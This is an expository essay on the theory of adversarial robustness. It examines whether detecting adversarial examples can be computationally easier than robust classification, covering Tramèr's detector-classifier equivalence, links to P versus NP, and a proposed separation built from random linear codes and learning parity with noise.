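# Whether adversarial examples can be detected efficiently where they cannot be classified efficiently

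## Detectors, robust classifiers and the meaning of "efficient"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Typically, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice, yet an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Defenders have tried to build two kinds of model against such attacks. A robust classifier must label every input correctly, even after an attacker has altered it. A detector can either label an input or reject it, written ⊥, and an attack fails if the detector rejects the altered input.

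Most researchers took detection to be the easier task. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, compared two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Defence A labels every image, and its makers claim 90 per cent accuracy when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 4 of the 255 steps on its scale. Defence B may reject images, and its makers claim 90 per cent accuracy against shifts of up to 8 steps. B succeeds on a photograph if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy. Tramèr proved that each claim implies the other if the running time of the resulting model is ignored. The proof turns a detector into a robust classifier using a search that may take exponential time. The dispute is over whether some tasks have a fast detector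 but no fast robust classifier.

### Risk with and without rejection

A classification task is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label. Inputs drawn from this distribution are called natural. An attacker may move an input by at most a distance ε, the perturbation radius. The distance between two inputs is given by a metric d(x, x̂). For images, common metrics are the largest change in any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm) and Euclidean distance (ℓ2). For bit strings, the metric is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

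Tramèr then defines three error rates for a model f:

Risk: R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

Robust risk: R_adv^ε(f) = E[ max 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

Robust risk with detection: R_adv-det^ε(f) = E[ max 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

Here E is the average over natural pairs, 1{…} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and each maximum runs over all points x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε. A single harmful point within the radius makes the maximum 1, so each formula gives a share of natural inputs on which the model fails. Suppose that out of 100 photographs a detector mislabels 3 originals and rejects 2 others, and that for each of another 10 some allowed alteration gets a wrong label without being rejected. The detector's risk is 5 per cent and its robust risk with detection is 15 per cent.

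The two rejected originals count as errors because ⊥ is not the correct label, so the condition f(x) ≠ y holds for them. This condition makes a program that rejects everything fail on every natural input. Otherwise that program would have a perfect score, since no attacker could make it return a wrong label. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same rule by defining security as a game, as is done in cryptography. An attacker who leaves the input unchanged wins if the model returns anything other than the correct label, including a rejection. An attacker who changes the input wins only if the change stays within the radius and the model returns a wrong label instead of rejecting. The paper notes that if rejecting unchanged inputs did not count as an error, a model could have a lower risk under attack than without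 one. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) also uses this convention.

Under this rule, a detector may reject any altered input without penalty, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that if a self-driving car's model rejects a barely altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in. They tested an existing detector, CCAT, on the MNIST handwritten digits. Against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, it had 75.5 per cent robust accuracy with detection, and it rejected only 1.82 per cent of the clean images. Yet for 99.3 per cent of the test images, it rejected some alteration no larger than 0.02. Chen and colleagues therefore add a parameter α between 0 and 1 and count rejections within distance αε of the original input as errors. Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's measure for detectors, and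 α = 1 gives the robust risk of a classifier. The computational question concerns α = 0, and a model that does well there may still be inconvenient to use because it rejects slightly altered inputs.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose every natural input is one of two points on a line, either 0, labelled "cat", or 10, labelled "dog", with equal probability. A detector can return "cat" at 0 and below, "dog" at 10 and above, and reject (⊥) in between. An attacker who shifts either point by less than 10 puts it in the gap, where the detector rejects it, or moves it away from the other point, where the detector still labels it correctly. The robust risk with detection is therefore zero at every radius below 10. At radius 10, the attacker can move a cat to 10, where any detector that labels natural dogs correctly must return "dog".

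A classifier must also label the gap. The best classifier cuts the line at 5, which gives a robust risk of zero at every radius below 5. At radius 5, an adversary can move inputs from either class to the midpoint, so any label there is wrong for one of the two classes. Every classifier therefore has a robust risk of at least 50 per cent at radius 5 and above, however much computation it uses.

The factor of two also holds beyond the line. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that when every two classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy against attacks up to r (whether r itself is included depends on how the exact midpoint is treated). *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example of two classes in the plane exactly 2r apart, where no classifier can be robust beyond r. The example also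 shows that robustness can require a much more specific boundary than accuracy does, since many straight lines separate the two classes but only one is robust up to r.

On the line, simple arithmetic also converts either kind of model into the other. The classifier that cuts at 5 becomes a detector for radius 9 if it rejects everything within 4.5 of the cut, that is, from 0.5 to 9.5. Chen and colleagues prove for two-class tasks in general that rejecting a band of half-width ε/2 around a classifier's boundary gives a detector whose robust risk with detection at ε is no higher than the classifier's robust risk at ε/2. The reverse conversion takes a rejected point, such as 3, finds an accepted point close to it, here 0, and returns that point's label, "cat". This is nearest-point decoding, the computationally demanding step in Tramèr's conversion. On a line it takes one comparison, but among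 strings of 100 bits, about 19 trillion lie within Hamming distance 10 of any given string, and the detector may accept very few of them.

### Where computation can run out

On a task of fixed size such as CIFAR-10, the word "efficient" has no exact meaning, because any computation on it takes some fixed number of steps. Theorists instead consider a family of tasks, one for each input length n, and call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying all n-bit strings takes 2ⁿ steps, so it is not efficient. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, use this definition but warn that polynomial time is a coarse stand-in for efficiency. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient but be too slow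 to use.

Computation can be limited during training, when an algorithm turns examples into a model, or at inference, when the finished model processes one input. Results about one need not carry over to the other. Tramèr's conversion uses the trained detector unchanged and does all its searching at inference, so it needs no further examples or training. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, set separate budgets for training, inference and the attacker. Their attacker may submit any input, even one far from every natural input, so there is no radius to halve. They note that Tramèr's equivalence holds only if one ignores computation, and that it does not apply to their model.

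The attacker's computing power also matters. An unbounded attacker finds any harmful alteration that exists within the radius, and the maxima in Tramèr's formulas describe this attacker. A bounded attacker has only polynomial time. In the game that Garg and colleagues define, a challenger trains a model, draws a fresh pair (x, y) and gives it to the attacker, who may query the model and draw further examples before returning an altered input. The adversarial risk is the highest probability of winning that any attacker in a chosen class achieves. If the class includes all attackers, this is the unbounded case, but if it includes only polynomial-size circuits, the risk may be far lower because they may be unable to find the harmful alterations that exist.

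Limiting the attacker to polynomial time may also leave the error just as high. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that if the n coordinates of an input are independent and the model starts with some constant error rate, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples by changing on the order of √n coordinates. Limiting the attacker's computation therefore helps on some tasks and not on others, and anyone who relies on it has to show that it helps on their task.

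Degwekar and colleagues define two meanings of "no efficient robust classifier". In the first, every polynomial-size program fails, even one written with full knowledge of the task. In the second, an efficient robust program exists, but no polynomial-time learner can produce it from examples. To illustrate the second, suppose that labelling altered inputs requires a key of a few hundred bits that the examples do not reveal. A program containing the key is fast and robust, but a learner that sees only examples cannot write it. Degwekar and colleagues also set a strict standard for failure. On a two-class task, a single polynomial-time attacker, fixed in advance, must hold every efficient classifier's accuracy to within a negligible amount of 50%.

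Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, had earlier built a task where the difficulty is in learning a robust classifier. Even a simple linear separator can label the task's natural inputs, and a learner with unlimited time needs only polynomially many examples to find a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as most known methods do, needs exponentially many queries to find one. Tramèr observes that computational hardness results for robust classification do not rule out detectors. A detector for such a task would yield only a slow robust classifier, which the hardness results allow.

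Proofs that no fast program exists usually start from a problem that people believe to be hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nearest-point decoding is a search of this kind when the detector is fast, because one can check a candidate by measuring its distance from the input and running the detector on it. If every problem in NP had a polynomial-time solution, which few theorists expect, this search would be fast, and any task with an efficient detector would have an efficient robust classifier at half the radius. A claim that some task has an efficient detector but no such classifier must therefore assume at least that some NP problems are hard.

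A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Assuming that one-way functions exist is stronger than assuming that some NP problems are hard on average. Degwekar and colleagues explain that average-case hardness only requires a way to generate hard problems, whereas a one-way function lets one generate hard problems together with their solutions.

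Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time algorithm, given a sample from one of them, can tell which it came from noticeably better than chance. If altered images of cats and altered images of dogs are computationally indistinguishable, no efficient classifier can reliably label them, even if one with unlimited computation would make no mistakes.

### The question

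The question is whether there is a family of classification tasks, with a metric and a radius ε, on which some polynomial-time detector has low robust risk with detection at ε but no polynomial-time classifier has low robust risk at ε/2. Such a family would be a computational separation between detection and classification. Under the learnability reading, a separation requires a polynomial-time learner that produces the detector from examples, and a proof that no such learner produces a classifier with low robust risk at ε/2. The detector has to meet the same standard as the classifier, because otherwise the comparison is between a model someone built with inside knowledge and one an algorithm had to find.

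The example on the line shows why the radius is halved. At radius 7, the detector never fails, but every classifier fails at least half of the time because the two points are 10 apart and the balls of radius 7 around them overlap. Comparing detectors and classifiers at the same ε would let such examples settle the question without revealing anything about computation. Tramèr's theorem guarantees that wherever a detector works at ε, some classifier, perhaps a very slow one, does equally well at ε/2. If every fast classifier fails at ε/2, the cause must therefore be computational. Failure at a smaller radius would also count, since a classifier that fails against weak attacks also fails against stronger ones.

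That guarantee requires the detector to withstand computationally unbounded attackers. If it withstands only polynomial-time attackers, then close to a natural input there may be accepted points with wrong labels that those attackers cannot find but an unlimited search might well find. Nearest-point decoding could return one of those labels, so Tramèr's theorem no longer guarantees a robust classifier at ε/2, even a slow one. The cleanest separation would therefore pair a detector that withstands every attacker with a polynomial-time attack that defeats every efficient classifier.

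## The case that a detector gains at most a factor of two

Tramèr proved two theorems, one for converting a detector into a classifier and one for the reverse. His Theorem 4 shows that, for any metric, one can turn a detector with risk α and robust risk with detection β at radius ε into a classifier with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at radius ε/2. For example, a detector with a risk of 5 per cent and a robust risk with detection of 15 per cent at 8 colour steps gives a classifier with a risk of at most 5 per cent and a robust risk of at most 15 per cent at 4 steps.

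### From a detector to a classifier

The classifier receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search for a point x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for x′.
3. If no such point exists, return a random label.

The classifier copies the detector on every natural input that the detector accepts, so its risk is no higher than the detector's. For the robust risk, Tramèr shows that wherever an attacker with radius ε/2 defeats the classifier, an attacker with radius ε defeats the detector. Suppose the attacker moves a natural input x, whose correct label is y, to a point x̂ at most ε/2 away, and the classifier returns a wrong label. There are three ways this can happen:

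- The detector accepted x̂ and returned the wrong label itself. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector fails on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the classifier took a wrong label from an accepted point x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. An attacker with radius ε could have moved x straight to x′, so the detector fails on x.
- The detector rejected x̂ and everything within ε/2 of it, so the classifier guessed. But x is within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector rejects x too. Rejecting a natural input is an error, so the detector fails on x.

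The classifier therefore fails at ε/2 only on natural inputs where the detector fails at ε, and these are a share β of all natural inputs.

The search in step 2 can stop at the first accepted point, even if a closer one exists. If the detector succeeds on x, then x is an accepted point within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector correctly labels every other accepted point within that distance of x̂. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, how many classes there are or how the natural inputs are distributed.

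Theorem 4 needs the triangle inequality, which some realistic attacks violate. Tramèr gives the example of adversarial patches, where the attacker may repaint one small block of adjacent pixels, and the attack is usually measured by the size of that block. An attacker who repaints a small block in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right has made two small changes, but any single block that covers both is almost as large as the picture. The theorem does not apply to patches unless someone finds a suitable metric for them.

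### From a classifier to a detector

Theorem 5 is the converse. One can turn a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector whose risk, and whose robust risk with detection at ε, are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches for a point within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

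Suppose the classifier is robust at a natural input x, meaning that it gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of x. The detector finds no disagreement around x and returns y. If an attacker moves x to a point x̂ at most ε away and the detector accepts x̂, then the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier gives the midpoint the label y and gives x̂ the same label. The detector therefore labels x̂ correctly.

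Unlike the conversion in Theorem 4, this one loses accuracy on natural inputs. The new detector rejects every natural input within ε/2 of the classifier's decision boundary, including those the classifier labelled correctly. Its accuracy on natural inputs therefore equals the classifier's accuracy under attack. For example, a classifier that is right on 95 per cent of natural images and 80 per cent of attacked ones becomes a detector that is right on only 80 per cent of natural images.

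Tramèr states Theorem 5 for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, and some metrics don't guarantee one. Let the natural inputs be the three-bit strings 000 and 111, with different labels, and let the classifier take a majority vote of the bits. Under Hamming distance this classifier is robust at radius 1.5, because an attacker with that radius can flip only one bit. At radius 3 the attacker can turn 000 into 111, so no detector can work. The theorem fails here because no string is within 1.5 of both 000 and 111. A simple repair is to state the result in whole bits, so that if a classifier withstands t flipped bits, the construction gives a detector that withstands 2t. The gap does not affect Theorem 4, the direction that matters for a separation.

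The factor of two also depends on never counting the rejection of an altered input as an error. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of Theorem 5, for two classes and distances that come from a norm, in which rejecting an input altered by αε or less counts as an error. If the detector rejects everything within δε of the classifier's boundary, its robust risk at ε is at most the classifier's robust risk at the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε. The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes both equal to (1 + α)ε/2. The detector's radius is then twice the classifier's when α = 0, only a third larger when α = 1/2, and no larger when α = 1. Chen and colleagues also show that on some simple tasks no detector can do better than their bound.

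Theorem 5, like Theorem 4, needs a search at inference, but the search in Theorem 5 has faster substitutes. Some classifiers come with a fast procedure that can certify that their label is constant throughout a ball. Tramèr notes that a detector can accept only the inputs that pass this test. The test may fail on safe inputs, which causes needless rejections but no wrong labels. Chen and colleagues instead look for a disagreeing label with a few steps of gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most weakens the current label. If this misses a disagreement, the detector accepts an input it should have rejected. The loss of clean accuracy also limits how far they can search. On CIFAR-10 they allowed the model to reject about 5 per cent of the untouched images that it labelled correctly, which left a search radius of 0.0055, or 1.4 colour steps. The full construction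 would need a radius of 4 colour steps for attacks of 8 colour steps.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares his construction to the way a receiver corrects errors in a noisy message. A code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, and a sender transmits only codewords. If every pair of codewords differs in at least d positions, a receiver can detect up to d − 1 flipped bits, because that many flips cannot turn one codeword into another. The receiver can also correct up to (d − 1)/2 flips, rounded down, by choosing the nearest codeword, because no string can be that close to two codewords.

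The Hamming code of length 7 has 16 codewords among the 128 strings of seven bits, and any two of them differ in at least three positions. A receiver can therefore use the code either to detect up to two flipped bits or to correct any single flip. Each codeword and the seven strings one flip away from it form a group of eight, and the 16 groups account for all 128 strings. Every string is therefore either a codeword or one flip away from exactly one codeword.

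In the comparison, natural inputs are codewords, an adversarial example is a codeword with errors, the detector is a receiver who checks for errors, and the classifier is a receiver who corrects them. Classification has looser requirements than coding in some respects. Two natural inputs with the same label may be arbitrarily close together, since confusing them does no harm. The detector may accept points that are not natural inputs, provided that it correctly labels those an attacker can reach. Theorem 4 still holds when the detector fails on some inputs, because the classifier can fail only on those inputs.

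With the Hamming code, correcting an error takes hardly more computation than detecting it. The receiver computes three parity checks, and the pattern of failed checks shows which bit was flipped. For many other codes, nobody knows a fast way to correct errors that are easy to detect, so codes are a natural place to look for a separation between detection and correction.

### Where the cost lies

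The construction in Theorem 4 does not change training. The only computation it adds is at inference, where it must find an accepted point within ε/2 of a rejected input.

Checking every point is infeasible for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can shift by up to 4 steps in either direction, it has nine possible settings, so there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to try. A search can instead start at the rejected input and keep moving in whichever direction brings the detector closer to accepting. This works if the problem is convex, because then a search that can no longer improve has found the best solution. Tramèr points out that a deep neural network is not a convex function. The search may therefore stop where every small move takes the detector further from accepting, even if the ball contains an accepted point elsewhere.

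Some detectors make the search easy. Suppose a detector for two classes computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, accepts when the sum is above 1 or below −1, and rejects in between. The accepted point nearest to a rejected input has a sum of the same sign as the input's, so the classifier only has to compute that sign. More generally, if the points that the detector assigns to each label form a convex region with a simple description, standard optimisation methods can find the closest point in each region.

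Linear structure also helps in training. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm for learning robust linear classifiers with no loss of radius. The paper also proves that robust learning is computationally hard for classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial, even if the learner may settle for a radius smaller by a factor that grows slowly with the number of dimensions. Halving the radius would not avoid this hardness. The result is about learning and does not show that searching around a trained quadratic model is hard.

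The search is also feasible when the input has few coordinates. A ReLU network, the most common kind of neural network in this theory, divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so an algorithm can solve an easy problem in every region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of regions as at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d), for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer. With d and ℓ fixed, the running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the network. For a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, the bound on the number of regions is on the order of 10,000 for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten.

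Froese and colleagues prove that this enumeration is close to the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. Under this assumption, any algorithm that handles all networks of a fixed depth has a running time whose exponent grows at least in proportion to d. If the depth may grow, the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed number of inputs. These bounds apply to the worst network of each size, so they don't settle whether the search is hard on a detector trained on photographs.

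### The search as an NP problem

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) study the attacker's problem of deciding whether any point within a given radius of an input is labelled differently from that input by a given classifier. They assume that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as digital images do. If the classifier runs in polynomial time, the problem is in NP, just as nearest-point decoding is when the detector is fast. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The proof builds a network that computes a given logical formula, so that finding a differently labelled input means finding values that make the formula true.

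If we treat ⊥ as another label, Marro and Lombardi's problem includes the search in Theorem 4, because a point whose label differs from a rejected input's is an accepted point. The search in Theorem 5 is also for a point with a different label. Marro and Lombardi propose a defence, Counter-Attack, that attacks its own classifier around each input, much as the detector in Theorem 5 does. Running this defence with an exact attack is NP-hard.

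Together, the two papers connect the dispute to the question of whether P equals NP. The connection is a deduction from their results. Let the inputs be n-bit strings, and suppose that the detector runs in polynomial time and that the distance between two strings takes polynomial time to compute. For a rejected input x̂ and a label c, consider the question:

*Is there a point within ε/2 of x̂ to which the detector gives the label c?*

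This question is also in NP, so if P = NP, it can be answered in polynomial time. The classifier can then run the polynomial-time algorithm once for each label (ten times for CIFAR-10) and return a label for which the answer is yes, without finding the accepted point. If the detector succeeds on the natural input from which x̂ came, the proof of Theorem 4 shows that the answer is yes for the correct label and no for every other label.

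So if P = NP, there is no separation. This holds whether efficiency is required of the finished programs or of the learner that produces them, because a learner that outputs a detector can attach the extra procedure to it. An unconditional proof of a separation would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which has been an open problem for more than fifty years.

However, the assumption that P ≠ NP may not be enough to prove a separation. Marro and Lombardi's proof uses networks that encode logical formulas, chosen without regard to how likely they are to arise in practice. Such a network need not be a good detector for any task. A separation requires a detector that succeeds on most natural inputs. It also requires that a large share of those inputs have altered versions nearby that no fast classifier labels correctly.

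Basing a separation on NP-completeness faces a further obstacle. Suppose a task has two labels, "cat" and "dog", and an altered input lies near a natural one on which the detector succeeds. A nearby point that the detector accepts then gives a short proof of the correct label, whichever of the two it is. For an NP-complete problem, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, nobody knows a short proof for every "no". A standard translation of an NP-complete problem into this labelling problem would supply such proofs, which few theorists think exist. Problems from cryptography are more promising, since they usually come with known solutions.

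Worst-case hardness also implies little about how hard the search is on ordinary networks. Marro and Lombardi ran seven standard attacks on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the closest adversarial example the attacks found with the true closest one. On average, the attacks overestimated the distance by 2.04 to 4.65 per cent. The networks were small enough for an exact comparison, and they were ordinary classifiers rather than detectors with few accepted points. Even so, the finding makes it risky to infer from NP-hardness alone that a given detector would be hard to convert.

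### Which limits carry over to detectors

By Theorem 4, many negative results about classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier, fast or slow, can achieve a certain combination of risk and robust risk at radius r, then no detector can achieve it at radius 2r, because the construction would turn that detector into a classifier that achieves it at radius r. Tramèr calls such results information-theoretic because they hold however much computation is available.

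One of his examples is a trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019. On certain tasks, any classifier that does well enough on natural inputs must have a high robust risk at some radius ε. Theorem 4 then implies that any detector that does equally well on natural inputs must have a high robust risk with detection at radius 2ε. His paper gives the detector's radius as ε/2. This appears to be a mistake, since the theorem does not support it. For example, on the line with "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 10, every classifier fails on at least half of the inputs at radius 5, but a detector can avoid all failures at radius 2.5.

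Lower limits on the number of training examples carry over from classifiers to detectors in the same way. If 1,000 examples were enough to learn a good detector at radius 2r, adding the search would give a good classifier at radius r from the same examples. So if learning a robust classifier at r takes at least 10,000 examples with any method, learning a detector at 2r does too. Tramèr applies this to a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can require more data than ordinary learning. He also shows that a result on the difficulty of resisting several types of alteration at once extends to detectors.

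Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, found a setting in which rejection does improve the known guarantees on how much training data is needed. Their learner sees the test inputs, possibly altered and without labels, before choosing a model. It then applies the rejection rule from Theorem 5 with a search radius of ε/3. The number of training examples in their guarantee grows linearly with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. Their bound for models that reject grows exponentially when the learner can't see the test inputs. The new guarantee tolerates alterations three times as large, with the same data, as the earlier guarantee for learners that see the test inputs but may not reject.

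This does not contradict Tramèr's theorem, which concerns a detector that stays fixed while the attacker searches for alterations. Here, the model depends on the altered inputs. The comparison is also only between proven guarantees, and the true limits may be closer together. The guarantee of Palumbo and colleagues also has a gap, because the learner is not given the original test inputs and may fail to find any model that meets the required conditions.

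Computational hardness results for classification do not carry over to detection, as Tramèr notes, because the classifier in Theorem 4 is slow. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, construct a two-class task for which there is a classifier that withstands alterations about as large as the inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, however, no efficient algorithm can learn the task. Theorem 4 leaves open whether such tasks have efficient detectors. An efficient detector at twice the radius at which classification is hard would separate efficient detection from efficient classification.

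### Whether a faster conversion is likely

The main open problem Tramèr names is finding an efficient way to convert between the two kinds of model. He writes that this "seems implausible", at least by searching for a nearby accepted point.

A simple argument supports him for any conversion that can only run the detector and look at its answers. Suppose the natural inputs are 2¹⁰⁰ random strings of 1,000 bits, each with a random label. Almost certainly, every two of them differ in more than 200 positions. A detector that accepts only these strings, and returns their labels, then withstands every attacker who may flip up to 200 bits. Now suppose an attacker flips 100 random bits of a natural input. To recover its label, the conversion has to find the original string among more than 10¹³⁹ candidates, and nearly every query to the detector returns ⊥. Training examples do not help, because the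 labels of other strings are independent of this one, so a fast conversion can do little better than guess.

The argument does not establish a separation, because a detector for a random set of strings has no short program and would have to store a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries. A separation needs a set of inputs structured enough for a small program to recognise its members, but not structured enough for a small program to find the nearest member. The argument also does not rule out conversions that examine the detector's code or retrain the model for the new purpose.

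For ordinary data such as photographs, Tramèr makes the stronger claim that a detector that works at ε should be about as surprising as a classifier that works at ε/2, even though the classifier in his theorem is slow. This comparison would be weak if slow classifiers were much easier to build than fast ones, but Tramèr knows of no way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust on such data, and he cites evidence that the limit is the amount of data. He is therefore suspicious of any detector that implies a slow classifier more robust than any known, and he uses this to check 14 published detectors. He makes an exception for certified robustness, where a slow method helps because it can check every point in the ball.

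He adds that the classifier in Theorem 4 uses unlimited computation only at inference, to search using a detector trained by ordinary means. He presumes that this classifier is weaker than one trained without computational limits. This is right if unlimited training may produce a model of unlimited size, because such a model could store the Theorem 4 classifier's answer to every possible input. The presumption can fail if the trained model must be small and fast, because a slow search may find labels that no small model can compute, however long that model is trained.

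Tramèr accepts that robust classifiers may need an impractical amount of computation on some artificial tasks, such as those built from cryptography. He doubts that this is true of photographs, because he presumes that human vision, an efficient natural process, is robust to small changes in them. If that presumption is right, a fast robust classifier for photographs exists. There could still be a separation between detection and classification if no efficient learner can find that classifier. Human vision is shaped by evolution and years of experience, while a learner on CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled images.

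## The case for a separation from error-correcting codes

Most linear error-correcting codes appear to have the structure that a separation needs. Anyone can quickly check whether a string is a codeword, but nobody knows a fast way to correct many errors in a random linear code. One can use such a code to build a task with a fast detector that works against every attacker at radius ε. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast learner can produce a classifier for this task that is robust at ε/2. The argument below is derived from known results about codes, not taken from a published paper. The most similar published task is by Degwekar and colleagues.

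### A task built from a random code

Let G be a table of random bits with n rows and k columns, where n = 4k. A natural input is a codeword x = Gs, where s is a string of k random bits and sums are taken modulo 2. Each bit of x is the parity of some subset of the bits of s. The label of x is the first bit of s, and the metric is Hamming distance. A learner sees only labelled codewords, not G or s.

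A fast learner can build a detector in three steps:

1. Collect k + 20 labelled codewords. The chance that their sums fail to produce the whole code is about one in a million.
2. Use Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, to find n − k parity checks. Each check is a set of positions whose bits add up to zero in every codeword. A string that passes all the checks is a codeword, and the detector rejects every other string.
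3. To label a codeword, write it as a sum of training codewords and add up their labels modulo 2. This works because the first bit of a sum of secrets is the sum of their first bits.

The detector labels every natural input correctly. Let d be the code's minimum distance, the smallest number of positions in which two distinct codewords differ. The detector rejects every codeword with between 1 and d − 1 flipped bits. Its robust risk with detection is therefore zero at radius d − 1, even against an attacker who knows G and has unlimited computing power.

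In a linear code, d is the smallest number of ones in any nonzero codeword. With n = 4,000 and k = 1,000, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ codewords, and a random string of 4,000 bits has 858 or fewer ones with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁶, so d is about 858. The detector then withstands 857 flipped bits. It evaluates 3,000 parity checks, which takes at most 12 million single-bit operations. By Tramèr's theorem, a classifier that uses nearest-point decoding withstands 428 flips.

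### What the classifier has to solve

An attacker can flip each bit independently with probability 8 per cent. This flips about 320 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 17, so the total almost never exceeds 428. If it does, the attacker leaves the input unchanged. The attack requires no knowledge of the code or the classifier.

Each bit of the altered word is now the parity of a known subset of the bits of s, with an 8 per cent chance of being wrong. Recovering s from such equations is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) gives a common form of the hardness assumption, which says that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret with constant probability for all large k when the noise rate is a constant between 0 and 1/2. The algorithm may use as many equations as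 it has time to read. An altered codeword supplies only 4k, so a method that decodes it would also solve LPN in this form.

Without noise, Gaussian elimination recovers the secret quickly. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) calls the noisy version of this problem one of the longest-standing challenges in learning theory. The detector only has to solve equations without noise, because it can reject any word that fails a check, while the classifier has to label the noisy word.

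The simplest decoder, which Eugene Prange published in 1962, picks 1,000 of the 4,000 positions and solves the corresponding equations for s, assuming that the attacker flipped none of those positions. It then checks whether Gs differs from the received word in about 320 places. A guess succeeds with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2¹²⁰, averaged over all received words, including rare ones with unusually few flips. A word with exactly 320 flips takes about 2¹³⁹ guesses, while one with only 40 takes about 100,000, which is feasible.

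Faster methods exist, but none comes close to polynomial time at a constant noise rate. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) puts Prange's running time on the hardest inputs at about 2^(0.058n) for a codeword of n bits. Later work reduced the constant to 0.047, which for 4,000 bits would lower the number of steps from about 2²³² to 2¹⁸⁸. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman solves LPN in time 2^O(k/log k), but it needs about as many equations as steps. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) describes a variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky that takes somewhat longer, 2^O(k/log log k), and needs only k^(1+c) equations for a small constant c. For large k, that is still more than the 4k equations in one word.

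### Why a single bit is as hard as the whole secret

Solving LPN requires finding all of s, while the classifier only has to return the first bit of s. A reduction shows that this does not make the classifier easier to learn. If a fast learner produces classifiers that label 60 per cent of attacked inputs correctly, one can use it to find s in an LPN problem, which consists of a table G and a noisy word z = Gs + e.

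Pick a random string r of k bits, and write ⟨r, s⟩ for the parity of the bits of s at the positions where r has a 1. Choose a random invertible k × k table M whose first row is r, and set G′ = GM⁻¹ and s′ = Ms. Then G′s′ = Gs, so z is also a noisy codeword for the table G′ and the secret s′. The first bit of s′ is ⟨r, s⟩. Since G′ is as random as G, it defines an ordinary instance of the classification task. To make a training example for this instance, pick a random string u, compute G′u and label it with the first bit of u. Train the learner on these examples and apply its classifier to z to get a guess at ⟨r, s⟩.

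These guesses are right 60 per cent of the time on average, so for at least one LPN problem in nine, they are right for at least 55 per cent of the strings r. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that such guesses are enough to recover the secret.

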